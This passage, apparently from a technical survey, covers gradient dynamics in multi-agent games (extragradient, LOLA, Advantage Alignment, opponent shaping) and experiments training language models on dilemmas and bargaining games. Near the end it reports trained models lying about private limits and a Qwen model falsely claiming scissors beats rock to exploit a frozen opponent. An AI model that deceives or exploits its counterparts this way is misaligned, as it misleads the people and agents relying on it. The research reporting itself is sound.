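At η = 0.1, this multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √(0.84² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.93, whereas the plain update multiplies it by 1.077. The distance now halves in about ten updates instead of doubling in about nine. The method shrinks the distance here for any step size below ¼. It needs a second gradient measurement per update, which for language models means playing a second batch of games.

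In general, an eigenvalue λ gives the factor 1 + ηλ + η²λ² instead of 1 + ηλ. The added η²λ² term matters less as steps shrink, and in the limit of infinitely small steps the pair circles as before. A shared lean at the stag hunt's saddle grows by a factor of 1.24 per update instead of 1.2, so the pair still leaves the saddle.

Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, study LookAhead, a method similar to extragradient in which each model predicts only the other's step. The two methods are identical in two-action games, because a model's gain doesn't depend on its own probability. They prove that LookAhead with small enough steps converges to nearby stable fixed points in any smooth game and almost surely avoids saddles. The centre of matching pennies is a stable fixed point under their definition. But in their experiments on the repeated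 prisoner's dilemma, LookAhead learners mostly defected.

### Symplectic gradient adjustment

Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, damp rotation with an explicit correction. If R is the antisymmetric part of the Jacobian, the models follow

F + μRF

where μ sets the strength of the correction. In matching pennies, RF is (−16x, −16y), which points straight at the equilibrium. With μ equal to the step size, the update is exactly the extragradient one.

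In the earlier model with damping a, shared interest s and opposed interest k, the correction adds μk² to the average damping. With a = 0.1, s = 1 and k = 2, the pair needed a step size below about 0.066 and took about 417 updates to halve its distance from the rest point. Adding the correction with μ = 0.1 raises the step-size limit to about 0.32 and cuts the halving time to about 17 updates. With s = 2 and k = 1, however, the rest point is a saddle for every value of μ.

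A positive μ can also do harm. Suppose a is −0.1 instead, with s = 1 and k = 2, so each model's own choice at the rest point is its worst. Plain learning moves the pair away from the rest point, but the correction with μ = 0.1 makes them spiral into it. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore give a test for choosing the sign of μ during training, so that the correction strengthens attraction to stable points and repulsion from unstable ones.

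An older method, consensus optimization, uses the whole Jacobian to shrink the length of the joint update field. In a longer version of the 2018 paper, Letcher and colleagues show that this can lead two models with a common payoff to its lowest possible value. The symplectic correction avoids this because R is zero in such a game. The correction requires about two extra passes of backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in a neural network. Letcher and colleagues also ran experiments where a pair of networks learned to imitate 16 clusters of data. Plain gradient learning failed, and the corrected version converged quickly.

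A model that follows this correction may act against its own interest. In matching pennies with x = 0.3, y = 0.05 and μ = 0.1, heads gives the first model a higher payoff, but the adjusted direction is 0.2 − 0.48 = −0.28, towards tails. A developer who controls both models may accept this for the sake of stability, but two companies training rival models might not.

### Two learning speeds

Giving one model a permanently higher learning rate doesn't stop rotation in matching pennies, since it only turns the circles into ellipses. Changing the speeds during training does. Under a rule called "Win or Learn Fast", a model learns slowly while it is winning and quickly while it is losing. In matching pennies, one model wins while the other loses, and they swap every quarter turn. With very small steps, each quarter turn multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by

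√(slow rate / fast rate)

If the fast rate is four times the slow one, the distance halves every quarter turn and falls to a sixteenth of its starting value over a full loop. The rule converges to Nash equilibria in two-player, two-action games.

A constant difference in learning speed can also keep the players from converging to a point that is bad for one of them. In the earlier game with payoffs ½x² + 2xy and −y² − 2xy, learning at equal rates converged to the first player's worst choice. With learning rates c₁ and c₂, the eigenvalues sum to c₁ − 2c₂. If the first player learns more than twice as fast as the second, this sum is positive and the pair moves away from that point, because the second player can no longer respond quickly enough to reverse the first player's moves.

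### What a reference penalty does

A reference penalty also stabilizes learning, but it does so by changing the game. Suppose the starting model cooperates with probability r and the Kullback-Leibler penalty has weight β. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the first model's update is zero when

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ln(r / (1 − r)) − (1 + q)/β

Setting p = q gives the point where two identical models settle:

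| Starting cooperation | Penalty weight β | Final cooperation | Expected payoff each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 64% | 2.50 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 10% | 1.29 |
| 99% | 1 | 93% | 2.93 |
| 99% | 0.25 | 33% | 1.88 |

With r = 0.9 and β = 1, the eigenvalues for the two probabilities are about −5.3 and −3.3, so training returns quickly to this point after a small disturbance. But the point isn't an equilibrium of the original game, where either model could raise its payoff by about 1.64 by switching from cooperation to defection. If the developer removes the penalty and continues training, both models learn to defect.

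A model trained with the penalty doesn't learn to reciprocate either. Against a partner that always defects, the same model settles at 77% cooperation, more than against its twin, because defecting gains it only 1 point instead of 1.64. It earns 0.23 on average while the partner earns 4.07.

A strong penalty can also hold a pair at a poor result. In the stag hunt, if the starting model hunts the stag half the time, the eigenvalues at the mixed point become −4β ± 2. When β is above ½, the pair stays at that point and each model gets 2, although each would get 4 if both hunted the stag.

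### Penalties in Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy to win comparisons against any other policy, normally includes a reference penalty. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the penalty gives the preference game a unique equilibrium. There, the policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

(its probability under the starting model) × e^(its win rate / β)

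where the win rate is measured against the policy itself. A unique equilibrium doesn't guarantee that learning reaches it. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, compare algorithms by whether the final policy converges or only the average of all past policies. Plain online mirror descent, a relative of the replicator dynamic, has a guarantee only for the average. Nash-MD, from the paper that introduced this kind of training for language models, has one for the final policy, but the bound either falls only in proportion to the number of updates or levels off at an error that depends on the step size and β.

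Zhou and colleagues apply the extragradient step instead. With exact preferences and a suitable step size, the final policy approaches the equilibrium exponentially fast, and noisy preferences add only a constant error. We can compare the updates in the earlier example of three people with circular majority preferences, using a uniform starting model, β = 0.001 and a step size of 1. Near the equilibrium, the single-step version of their update moves the policy about 0.4% further away each time, while the extragradient version moves it about 0.6% closer.

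These guarantees assume a separate adjustable number for every answer. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) studies self-play with more general parametrised policies, though still under strong regularity assumptions. It proves that self-play converges if the penalty is strong enough compared with how quickly the policy can change as its weights change. With a weaker penalty, each update may change the opponent too much and make learning unstable.

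Their remedy keeps the penalty for moving away from the starting model and adds a second penalty for moving away from a recent version of the policy. The algorithm solves this easier problem approximately, replaces the recent version with the result, and repeats. At the final equilibrium, the policy and its recent version are the same, so the second penalty does not affect where training ends. Adding this penalty removes the stability condition on β. Their practical version, Nash Prox, uses a running average of past weights as the recent version.

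In matching pennies, an exact proximal step with a squared-distance penalty updates each model using the gradient at the point where the pair will land. This gives the factor 1/|1 − ηλ|, which is 0.928 at η = 0.1 and stays below 1 for any step size. The extragradient step approximates this update and has a factor of 0.930.

All these methods require one policy's win to be the other's loss. When the policies' incentives are partly shared and partly opposed, training could converge perfectly and still leave both policies defecting.

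### Differentiating through the other model's update

To reach a better rest point, a model can take account of how its behaviour affects what the other learns. Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA) does this directly. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, start from a model that maximizes its payoff after the other model's next naive update:

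V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η∇₂V₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two models' weights, and ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to θ₂. For small η, this is approximately V₁ + η(∇₂V₁)·(∇₂V₂). Differentiating with respect to θ₁ gives three terms:

1. ∇₁V₁, the naive gradient.
2. η(∇₁∇₂V₁)∇₂V₂, which adjusts for where the other model is about to move. LookAhead consists of the first two terms.
3. η(∇₁∇₂V₂)∇₂V₁, the shaping term. It measures how the first model can change the other's gradient, weighted by how much the resulting move would benefit the first model.

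The original LOLA drops the second term and keeps the third.

In the single-round prisoner's dilemma, shaping pushes the first model further towards defection. The other model's gain from cooperating is −1 − p, so raising p increases its gain from defecting. This makes the shaping term negative, at −η(4 − p).

Shaping helps when a model can respond to what the other did. Take the dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, where cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other 3. The second model moves first and cooperates with probability q. The first then cooperates with probability g if the second cooperated and h if it defected. The payoffs are

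V₁ = 1 + 3q − [gq + h(1 − q)]

V₂ = 1 − q + 3[gq + h(1 − q)]

A naive first model lowers both g and h, since cooperating only costs it points. But the second model's gradient is −1 + 3(g − h), so it learns to cooperate once g − h passes the earlier threshold of ⅓. The shaping term is 3η(3 − g + h) for g and the negative of this for h. If all three probabilities start at ½ and η is 0.2, then:

| First model's probability | Naive gradient | Shaping term | Total |
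|---|---|---|---|
| g, cooperate after cooperation | −0.5 | +1.8 | +1.3 |
| h, cooperate after defection | −0.5 | −1.8 | −2.3 |

The first model is learning tit-for-tat, but this depends on the assumed size of the other model's update. With η = 0.05, the total for g would be −0.05, and the first model would start to cooperate less after cooperation. Once both models cooperate and the first has learned tit-for-tat, η must be above ⅙ to keep g at 1. At that point the first model could gain by defecting, because this short game ends after its move, unlike an indefinitely repeated one, so only continued shaping sustains cooperation.

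Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3 and a discount factor of 0.96. With exact gradients, pairs of LOLA learners played tit-for-tat 81% of the time and averaged −1.06 per round. Naive pairs averaged −1.98, close to the −2 that constant mutual defection gives. LOLA also converged in repeated matching pennies, playing the equilibrium policy 98.8% of the time, while naive learners never did. This convergence fits the formula, because in the single-round version the shaping term for x is −16ηx, the same pull towards the equilibrium as the symplectic correction.

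The main obstacle to using LOLA with language models is the amount of computation, which Piche and colleagues note grows with the square of the number of parameters. For two models with 7 billion parameters each, the matrix of second derivatives ∇₁∇₂V₂ would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. A developer can avoid storing the matrix by computing only its product with a vector, but estimates of the second derivatives from sampled games are very noisy.

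### Shaping without losing the equilibria

LOLA can also move two learners away from a good equilibrium. At an equilibrium, each model's own gradient is zero, but the shaping term need not be. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues illustrate this with two riders facing opposite ways on a tandem, whose payoffs are

V₁ = 2x − (x + y)² and V₂ = 2y − (x + y)²

In the tandem game, two riders each prefer to pedal in their own forward direction, and both are penalized if their forces, x and y, don't cancel. Naive learning stops wherever x + y = 1, and the payoffs there total 0. LOLA doesn't stop at those points because it adds a shaping term, which equals 4η there for both riders, where η is the step size. The term arises because each rider assumes that pushing harder will make the other give way. With η = 0.1, LOLA settles at x + y = 4/3, where the riders lose 4/9 each on average.

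LOLA makes this mistake because it assumes a naive partner even when the partner is also using LOLA. *COLA* (2022) tries to remove the inconsistency by having learners make correct assumptions about each other's updates. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) addresses a different weakness, namely that LOLA's result can depend on how the weights represent a policy.

Letcher, Foerster and colleagues' own repair, Stable Opponent Shaping, adds the shaping term to LookAhead with a weight between 0 and 1. Two rules limit the weight at every step, and the smaller limit applies:

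- If the shaping term opposes the LookAhead direction, the weight must be small enough for the combined update still to point partly in that direction. This prevents the pair from settling anywhere except at a fixed point of the original game.
- If the joint update field is shorter than a chosen threshold, the weight is at most the square of its length. At a length of 0.05, for example, the limit is 0.0025. Shaping therefore fades out near a fixed point.

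With small enough steps, the method has the same local guarantees as LookAhead. In the tandem game it reached the original equilibria, with average losses of 0. In the repeated dilemma it learned tit-for-tat about as often as LOLA did.

The second rule treats good and bad equilibria alike, so it can also switch shaping off near mutual defection. The team kept the threshold low, at 0.1 in the repeated dilemma, to keep the learners from settling at poor fixed points. The learners also started with cooperation probabilities scattered around ½, and a pair that starts close to constant defection may have more trouble leaving it.

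### Advantage Alignment

Advantage Alignment replaces LOLA's second derivatives with a product of two numbers. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the other player is more likely to take actions from which it expects a higher long-run payoff. An action's probability is proportional to e^(κQ), where Q is that expected payoff and κ measures how strongly the player responds to it. *LOQA* (2024) had already used this assumption to shape the other player through its action values instead of its weights.

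The derivation has two steps. First, if the other player does something that benefits the first model, the first model would like that action to have a higher Q for the other player. Second, the first model can raise this Q by acting in the other's interest in later rounds. Adding up over all earlier rounds gives the number that multiplies ∇ log π for the first model's action in round t:

A¹ₜ + κγ × (Σₖ₍ₖ<ₜ₎ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ) × A²ₜ

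An advantage, A, is how much better a player can expect to do after a round's joint action than it could expect before it. Each part has a simple role:

- A¹ₜ is the first model's own advantage in the current round. A naive learner would use only this.
- The sum in brackets is the first model's recent record. The discount factor γ gives recent rounds more weight.
- A²ₜ is the other player's advantage in the current round. It is positive if the joint action was good for the other player.

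Suppose γ = 0.9 and κ = 1, and the first model's advantages in the last two rounds were +1 and then +2. Its record is 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 1 = 2.61. If the advantages were −1 and then −2, the record would be −2.61. Suppose cooperating now gives the first model an advantage of −1 and the other player +2, while defecting gives them +1 and −2.

| First model's action | Naive weight | Weight after two good rounds | Weight after two bad rounds |
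|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1 | −1 + 4.70 = +3.70 | −1 − 4.70 = −5.70 |
| Defect | +1 | +1 − 4.70 = −3.70 | +1 + 4.70 = +5.70 |

Training therefore reinforces cooperation after good rounds and defection after bad ones. The shaping term is zero in the first round because there is no record yet, so any incentive to start by cooperating must come from A¹ₜ, which includes the effect on later rounds.

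This method needs no second derivatives, so a developer can add it to ordinary policy-gradient training by changing the advantages. For games with more than two players, *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) adds one such product for each of the other players. In their implementation, Duque and colleagues drop the discounting in the sum and divide by the number of rounds so far, which worked better in practice.

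Duque and colleagues trained small recurrent networks on 16-round dilemmas, and the learned policies resembled tit-for-tat. In a bargaining game, ordinary learners rewarded with the sum of both payoffs cooperated with each other but were easy to exploit. Advantage Alignment learners also cooperated with each other, but they resisted exploitation by agents that always defected. In a harder game, seven agents harvest apples that regrow only if other apples remain nearby. The researchers' best agent, from the best of ten training runs, scored 1.63 on a normalized scale, and the best baseline scored 0.94.

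The paper also gives a proof that the shaping term vanishes at every Nash equilibrium. The proof works for deterministic equilibria such as constant mutual defection, but it has a gap when players randomize. It averages the other player's advantage over the first model's actions, while the update uses the advantage of the actual joint action. In repeated chicken, for example, it is an equilibrium for both drivers to swerve with probability one half in every round. Whatever the second driver does, it does better when the first swerves. If the first driver swerved last round and the second went straight, the first has a negative record, so the shaping term makes it less likely to swerve next. If both swerved, the term makes the first more likely to swerve again. The pair can therefore leave this equilibrium, possibly for a better one.

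### Learning to shape over many updates

LOLA accounts only for the other model's next update. A model can instead learn by trial and error how its behaviour influences a series of the other model's updates. Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS) treats the other model's whole learning process as a longer game. It uses one agent to play and another to steer the first. Its successor, SHAPER, combines the two agents in a single recurrent network that carries its memory from one episode to the next.

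Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted this approach to language models as ShapeLLM. A trial consists of five episodes of twenty rounds each. The naive learner updates after each episode, while the shaper updates only after the trial, using the total reward from all five episodes. The shaper can therefore learn to give up points in the first episode if doing so changes the partner's policy in a way that earns the shaper more later. Its prompt contains the last joint action and a count of earlier outcomes, which lets it track how the partner is changing.

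The shaper does not need the partner's weights or its learning rule, but it gets only one update per trial and can learn only about effects that appear within that trial.

### Do these methods require too much information?

One objection is that a model wouldn't know how another model learns or what rewards it receives. The requirements differ considerably:

| Method | Information about the other model during training |
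|---|---|
| Extragradient | Its provisional policy |
| Symplectic gradient adjustment | Its gradient, and second derivatives of its payoff |
| LOLA and Stable Opponent Shaping | Its weights, payoff function and step size |
| Advantage Alignment | Its rewards |
| ShapeLLM | Its actions over several updates |

A developer training both models has all of this, and the finished models do not need it. Advantage Alignment, for example, produces a policy that acts only on what it can observe.

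The objection is stronger when rival organizations train the two models. Foerster and colleagues tried to address it by having each LOLA learner estimate the other's weights from the other's actions. They tested this in a game where two agents collect coins and can harm each other by taking the wrong colour. When learners had access to each other's weights, about 80% of the coins they took were their own colour. With estimated weights, this fell to about 60% and learning was less stable, partly because many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour. Advantage Alignment would need an estimate of the rival's rewards, and an estimate with the wrong sign would reverse the shaping term.

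### Can shaping be used to exploit?

Shaping is meant to raise the shaper's own payoff, and cooperation is only one way to do that. In the game of chicken, a model that always goes straight teaches a naive partner to swerve, and then earns 4 while the partner earns 1. If both models try this, they crash and each earn 0. Garcia Segura and colleagues found both exploitation and better coordination among language models, depending on the game.

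In the repeated dilemma, shaping can benefit both sides even when the gains are unequal. Foerster and colleagues report these average payoffs per round:

| Pair | First learner | Second learner |
|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and a naive learner | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| Two LOLA learners | −1.04 | −1.04 |

The naive learner does better against LOLA than against another naive learner, but would do even better by switching to LOLA. The researchers also tried a more elaborate learner that assumes its partner uses LOLA. Against a LOLA learner, it earned −1.17, less than LOLA would have earned in its place. This suggests little gain from an arms race of this kind, though they tested only gradient-based rules and left other ways of exploiting LOLA to future work.

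Advantage Alignment encourages reciprocity more directly, but it doesn't stop a model from exploiting a partner that cooperates unconditionally. Because such a partner never rewards or punishes the model's behaviour, the model's past advantages reflect only variations in its own behaviour and average out to about zero. Its immediate gain from defecting can then dominate. To prevent exploitation, the partner must also learn to respond to defection.

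## What happened when language models were trained to play games of cooperation and defection?

Unlike most of the learners discussed so far, a language model starts with tendencies from its earlier training. Some of these tendencies favour cooperation, so the main question is whether training on a game preserves or removes them.

### Before training on the game

A prompt alone can produce cooperation. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had copies of Google's Gemini Pro bid for shares of a resource. In the two-player version, each player receives a share in proportion to its bid, values the whole resource at 2 and pays what it bids. When prompted to maximise only the current round's payoff, the models played the Nash equilibrium, where each bids 0.5 and earns 0.5. Another prompt described a ten-round game, pointed out that both players would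 save money by lowering their bids together, and advised them to punish high bids. Bids then fell towards 0.1, where each player would earn 0.9. But a player facing a bid of 0.1 could earn about 1.21 in that round by bidding 0.35. Reinforcement learning would reward that higher bid, but the models' weights were frozen in this experiment, so the extra payoff could not change them.

Other frozen models cooperate less. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, found that recent models consistently defect in single-round dilemmas, with or without reasoning. Repeating the game increased cooperation, but it fell sharply when the other players kept changing. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperation varies across both providers and generations of models. In one of Malenfant's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 helped another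 agent in 46.3% of the decisions where helping lowered its own payoff. GPT-5.6 Sol never helped in 405 decisions where doing so would have lowered its payoff by 0.05.

Even the names of the actions can affect how often a model cooperates. Garcia Segura and colleagues had an untrained model play the first round of a prisoner's dilemma with different letters standing for the two actions. It cooperated 68% of the time when N stood for cooperate and Y for defect, but 12% of the time when the letters were I and X, respectively.

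General training can also change how a model cooperates. *Coopshift* (2026) follows an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model through training on human preferences, instructions, mathematics and code. It concludes that this training worsens a memory-related weakness in the model's cooperation, although no stage included the games used to test it.

### Self-play in bargaining games

*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024), an early training study with an encouraging result, trained GPT-3.5 on Deal or No Deal. In this game, two players divide a few books, hats and balls, which they value differently. They exchange messages and then submit private proposals. If the proposals are incompatible, both get nothing.

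The team set each player's reward to its own points plus λ times the other's. With λ = 1 the game is fully cooperative, with λ = −1 it is zero-sum, and with λ = 0 each player is rewarded only for its own points. In each of ten training rounds, the model played 500 games against itself, and the team then fine-tuned it on the dialogues with above-average rewards.

With λ = 0, the average score rose from 0.4 to 5.8, and with λ = 1 it rose from 0.7 to 12.1. Scores also rose in games with people, from 0.8 to 4.9 with λ = 0 and from 4.6 to 11.6 with λ = 1. Scores improved mostly because the models reached agreement more often. With λ = 0, the share of self-play games that ended in a valid deal rose from 6.8% to 96.4%, while the average score per deal stayed at roughly 6 points. Before training, the model often invented items or submitted proposals that contradicted what it had just agreed to.

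Demanding everything isn't always the better reply in this game, because a player who demands too much may get nothing. Even a selfish player therefore benefits from learning to agree, so the game doesn't test whether cooperation survives selfish training.

The zero-sum version failed because the model learned to submit what the other player should receive instead of what it wanted for itself. Two copies with the same habit could still reach valid deals, so agreement rose in self-play. But the model did not improve against GPT-4, and about 95% of preliminary games with people ended without agreement.

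A more recent bargaining study, *Used Car Salesbots?*, had a worse outcome. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained Qwen3-8B as a buyer, as a seller, or as both in joint self-play. In each round, both sides name a price and send a message. If the buyer's price is at least the seller's, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices. If they never agree, both get nothing. The buyer always values the item more than the seller does, so a deal is always possible.

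Joint training produced aggressive bargaining that favoured the seller and reduced the two sides' total payoff compared with the untrained model. A deal at any price divides the full gain from trade, so a lower total means more of the possible gain was lost to failed negotiations, which resemble crashes in the game of chicken. Training for profit also made the models less honest about their private limits.

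### Two naive copies in four small games

Garcia Segura and colleagues provide the most direct test of the two-action theory because they trained two separate models. Both started as copies of Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The team trained them with PPO, changing only small adapters (sets of weights added to the original network) and the part that predicts rewards. In each 20-round game, both models saw the payoffs and, after the first round, the actions both had taken in the previous round. A model received a penalty if it answered with anything other than one of the two permitted letters. After training, each pair played 100 test games.

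| Game | Prediction from the eigenvalues | What two naive models did | Average payoffs | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | both defect | both defected | 1.00, 1.00 | 5 |
| Matching pennies | circling, or an outward spiral with finite steps | oscillated near the mixed equilibrium | −0.03, 0.03 | 5 |
| Chicken | opposite actions | one swerved and the other went straight | 2.00, 2.00 | 10 |
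| Stag hunt | matching actions | both hunted hares in 90% of runs | 1.30, 1.30 | 10 |

The predictions come from single-round games, while these models could respond to the previous round. In the dilemma, those responses could have led to cooperation if each model had passed the earlier threshold, by being more than about 33 percentage points more likely to cooperate after its partner cooperated than after its partner defected. The team published the untrained model's response to each previous outcome for three pairs of letters other than C and D. With H and K, the model was on average only about one percentage point more likely to cooperate after the other player cooperated than after the other player defected, and with the other two pairs it was on average less likely to. If the model was no more likely to reciprocate with C and D, each copy's gradient pointed towards defection from the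 start.

In chicken, each model got 2 if both swerved and −5 if they crashed. If only one swerved, it got 1 and the other got 3. The gain from swerving is therefore 6 − 7q, where q is the other model's chance of swerving. The mixed rest point, where both models swerve with probability 6/7, is a saddle with eigenvalues ±7, so any difference between the models should grow. Both copies began with the same policy, which puts them exactly on the saddle's attracting line, so sampling noise must have created the first difference. The two average payoffs are equal, so each model must have got the higher payoff in about half the runs.

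The average of 2.00 is misleading here. It is exactly what both models would earn by always swerving, but no run ended that way.

The stag-hunt average of 1.30 also combines two different outcomes, because each model earned about 1 in nine runs and about 4 in the other. The eigenvalues predict that the models will end up choosing the same action, but not which one. All ten runs used the same starting model and prompt, so the one higher-earning run shows that noise can push a pair across the boundary between the two outcomes.

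The matching pennies result is harder to interpret. Training used an adaptive reference penalty as well as the lower learning rate described earlier, and the penalty could have damped the rotation. A slow outward spiral, a steady cycle and a pair settling at the equilibrium would all give an average payoff near zero.

### When one of the models shapes the other

The same study also paired a naive learner with a shaper trained by ShapeLLM, which learns from its total reward over five of the partner's updates. The results changed in every game:

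| Game | Shaper's payoff | Naive learner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the dilemma, the shaper began by cooperating often, then quickly reduced its cooperation to a level that kept its partner cooperating. Finally, it cooperated less and less until it defected almost every time. It earned at least 3.95 against partners that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. When the prompt showed the payoffs as a table, the result was less extreme, with the shaper earning 3.50 and its partner 0.53.

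The pair in the dilemma hadn't reached an equilibrium. The naive learner could have earned at least 1 per round, ten times what it got, by always defecting. A likely explanation is that it had almost stopped sampling defection and so rarely received evidence that defecting gave a higher payoff. In matching pennies, too, it could have raised its average from −0.99 to 0 by choosing at random. So we can't tell from these payoffs whether the exploitation would last if both models continued training.

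The outcomes in chicken and the stag hunt are more secure because neither model could gain if it alone changed its action. In the stag hunt, the shaper consistently moved the pair to the better equilibrium, which naive learners reached in only one run out of ten.

For the last row of the table, the researchers raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. Both models then learned to cooperate, although the naive learner could still have gained by defecting in any single round. Rewarding the shaper with the sum of both payoffs worked less well, because the shaper then preferred to cooperate whatever its partner did, and the partner learned to defect.

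These results required a lot of tuning. The team changed the shaper's learning rate, the limit on each update and the weight of the value-prediction loss between experiments. With default settings, outcomes varied greatly between runs. When the prompt listed the actions in reverse order, both models began by choosing the same action almost every time, and some runs stayed there because the models never tried anything else. In the dilemma, this looked like stable cooperation until the researchers added a temporary reward for exploration.

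### Larger models drift towards greed

Piche and colleagues trained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They used self-play. Each game had ten rounds, and the researchers tested three:

- **Iterated prisoner's dilemma.** The payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt calls the actions A and B and doesn't name the game, so a model can't simply recall advice about it.
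- **Split No-Comm.** Two players divide hats, books and balls without exchanging messages. Both can see that each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and the values change every round.
- **Trust-and-Split.** Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10, and the other values each at 1. Each sends a message before they both propose how many coins to take.

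In the two splitting games, a player receives

quantity × own proposal / max(quantity, sum of both proposals)

If both players ask for all ten coins, each gets five. The player who values the coins more earns 50 and the other earns 5, so each averages 27.5 if the roles alternate. If the player who values the coins less asks for nothing, the other earns 100, so cooperating in this way raises each player's average to 50.

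This makes Trust-and-Split a prisoner's dilemma. A greedy player that always asks for everything averages 52.5 against an honest cooperator, which averages 25. Cooperating lowers a player's own average by 2.5 per round and raises the other's by 25. Training removed cooperation even though the gain from defecting is small compared with the benefit at stake.

Ordinary group-baseline training led to greedy play in every game and model family. In the dilemma, all the models began with payoffs above the mutual-defection level of 1 and drifted down to it. In the splitting games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before they became greedy, while the Llama and Gemma models started with low rewards and went straight to greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the trained models told each other the truth about their hands but still asked for every coin.

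The dilemma used a discount factor of 0.9, well above the ⅔ that tit-for-tat needs, so heavy discounting of future rewards wasn't what prevented cooperation. The reference penalty had a weight of 0 in the dilemma and 0.001 in the other games, so it did little to keep the models near their starting behaviour. A stronger penalty might have preserved more cooperation, but that cooperation wouldn't last if the penalty were removed.

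### What Advantage Alignment changed

The team then trained Qwen2.5-7B with Advantage Alignment, which rewards a model for treating its partner according to how recent rounds have gone. In half of the training games, the model played against a saved earlier version of itself. The researchers ran eight seeds for each game (a seed fixes a run's random choices) and tested the resulting models with several partners. In the table, the first payoff belongs to the first player named:

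| Pair | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment with a cooperator | 134, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment with a greedy player | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Cooperator with a greedy player | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Greedy player with itself | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |

In the dilemma, the trained models also cooperated with themselves and with opponents that always cooperated. Against opponents that always defected, they lost little more than the first round, when they tried to cooperate.

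The models trained with Advantage Alignment were much harder to exploit than unconditional cooperators. In Trust-and-Split, cooperators trained on the sum of both players' payoffs earned 49.9 each with one another but only 17.5 against a greedy player. The Advantage Alignment models earned less with one another than these cooperators did, but lost far less to greedy partners. They also took some advantage of partners that cooperated unconditionally, so they hadn't learned to maximise the total payoff in every situation.

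Two of the eight seeds stayed at or converged to greedy payoffs in each splitting game, and one seed became unstable in the dilemma. If the two failed seeds in Trust-and-Split earned 27.5, the other six averaged about 46. The overall average of 41.6 is therefore lower than the successful runs' average, and it doesn't show that a quarter of the runs failed.

The failures seem to have been partly numerical. In the runs that performed poorly, the probabilities from the text-generation software stopped matching those calculated during training. The updates became less accurate, and the models increasingly failed to follow the required format, so they needed repeated attempts to produce valid moves, which slowed training. Low reward in these runs doesn't necessarily mean the model had found defection to be its best strategy.

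The method also failed to transfer to another model family without further tuning. In all three Trust-and-Split runs with Olmo 3 7B, entropy rose sharply after about 400 training steps and the outputs became malformed.

To see which changes mattered, the researchers removed one component at a time and ran three seeds of each version:

| Version | Dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
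| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No earlier versions as opponents | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No group baseline | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| No shaping term | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Without the shaping term, the models became greedy in every run, even though they still played against earlier versions of themselves. Playing against earlier versions made a large difference only in Split No-Comm. The group baseline mattered most in Trust-and-Split. It compares games with the same random seed, so the players get the same hands in every game in a group. This stops training from rewarding an action just because the player was dealt a winning hand.

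The strength of the shaping term also had to be tuned, because the models became greedy if it was too low. If it was too high, they could increase the term by doing badly themselves, since two negative advantages have a positive product. The team chose the smallest strength that reliably moved training away from greed, which was 0.5 in the dilemma, 1 in Split No-Comm and 2 in Trust-and-Split.

Prompting alone produced some of the same behaviour. An untrained Qwen model told to play tit-for-tat roughly did so in the dilemma, but similar instructions didn't produce robust cooperation in the splitting games.

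### How the training opponent affects the result

A model trained against a frozen opponent can specialise in exploiting it. Piche and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on Trust-and-Split against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort. The smaller model did poorly at first but began to exploit the larger one after about 50 training steps. It sometimes falsely stated that scissors beat rock, making its hand appear to win, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim. A single run against GPT-5 nano showed the same pattern after about 150 steps.

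In self-play, by contrast, the greedy models had told the truth about their hands, probably because lying no longer helped. Their opponent asked for every coin regardless of the message, whereas the frozen model still responded to what it was told.

Next, the researchers trained a new naive learner against a frozen Advantage Alignment model. On average across eight seeds, the learner began to cooperate, because greedy proposals led the frozen model to retaliate. This is good evidence that the frozen model's policy resists naive learners that train against it, but it doesn't show that the policy would stay the same if that model kept learning too.

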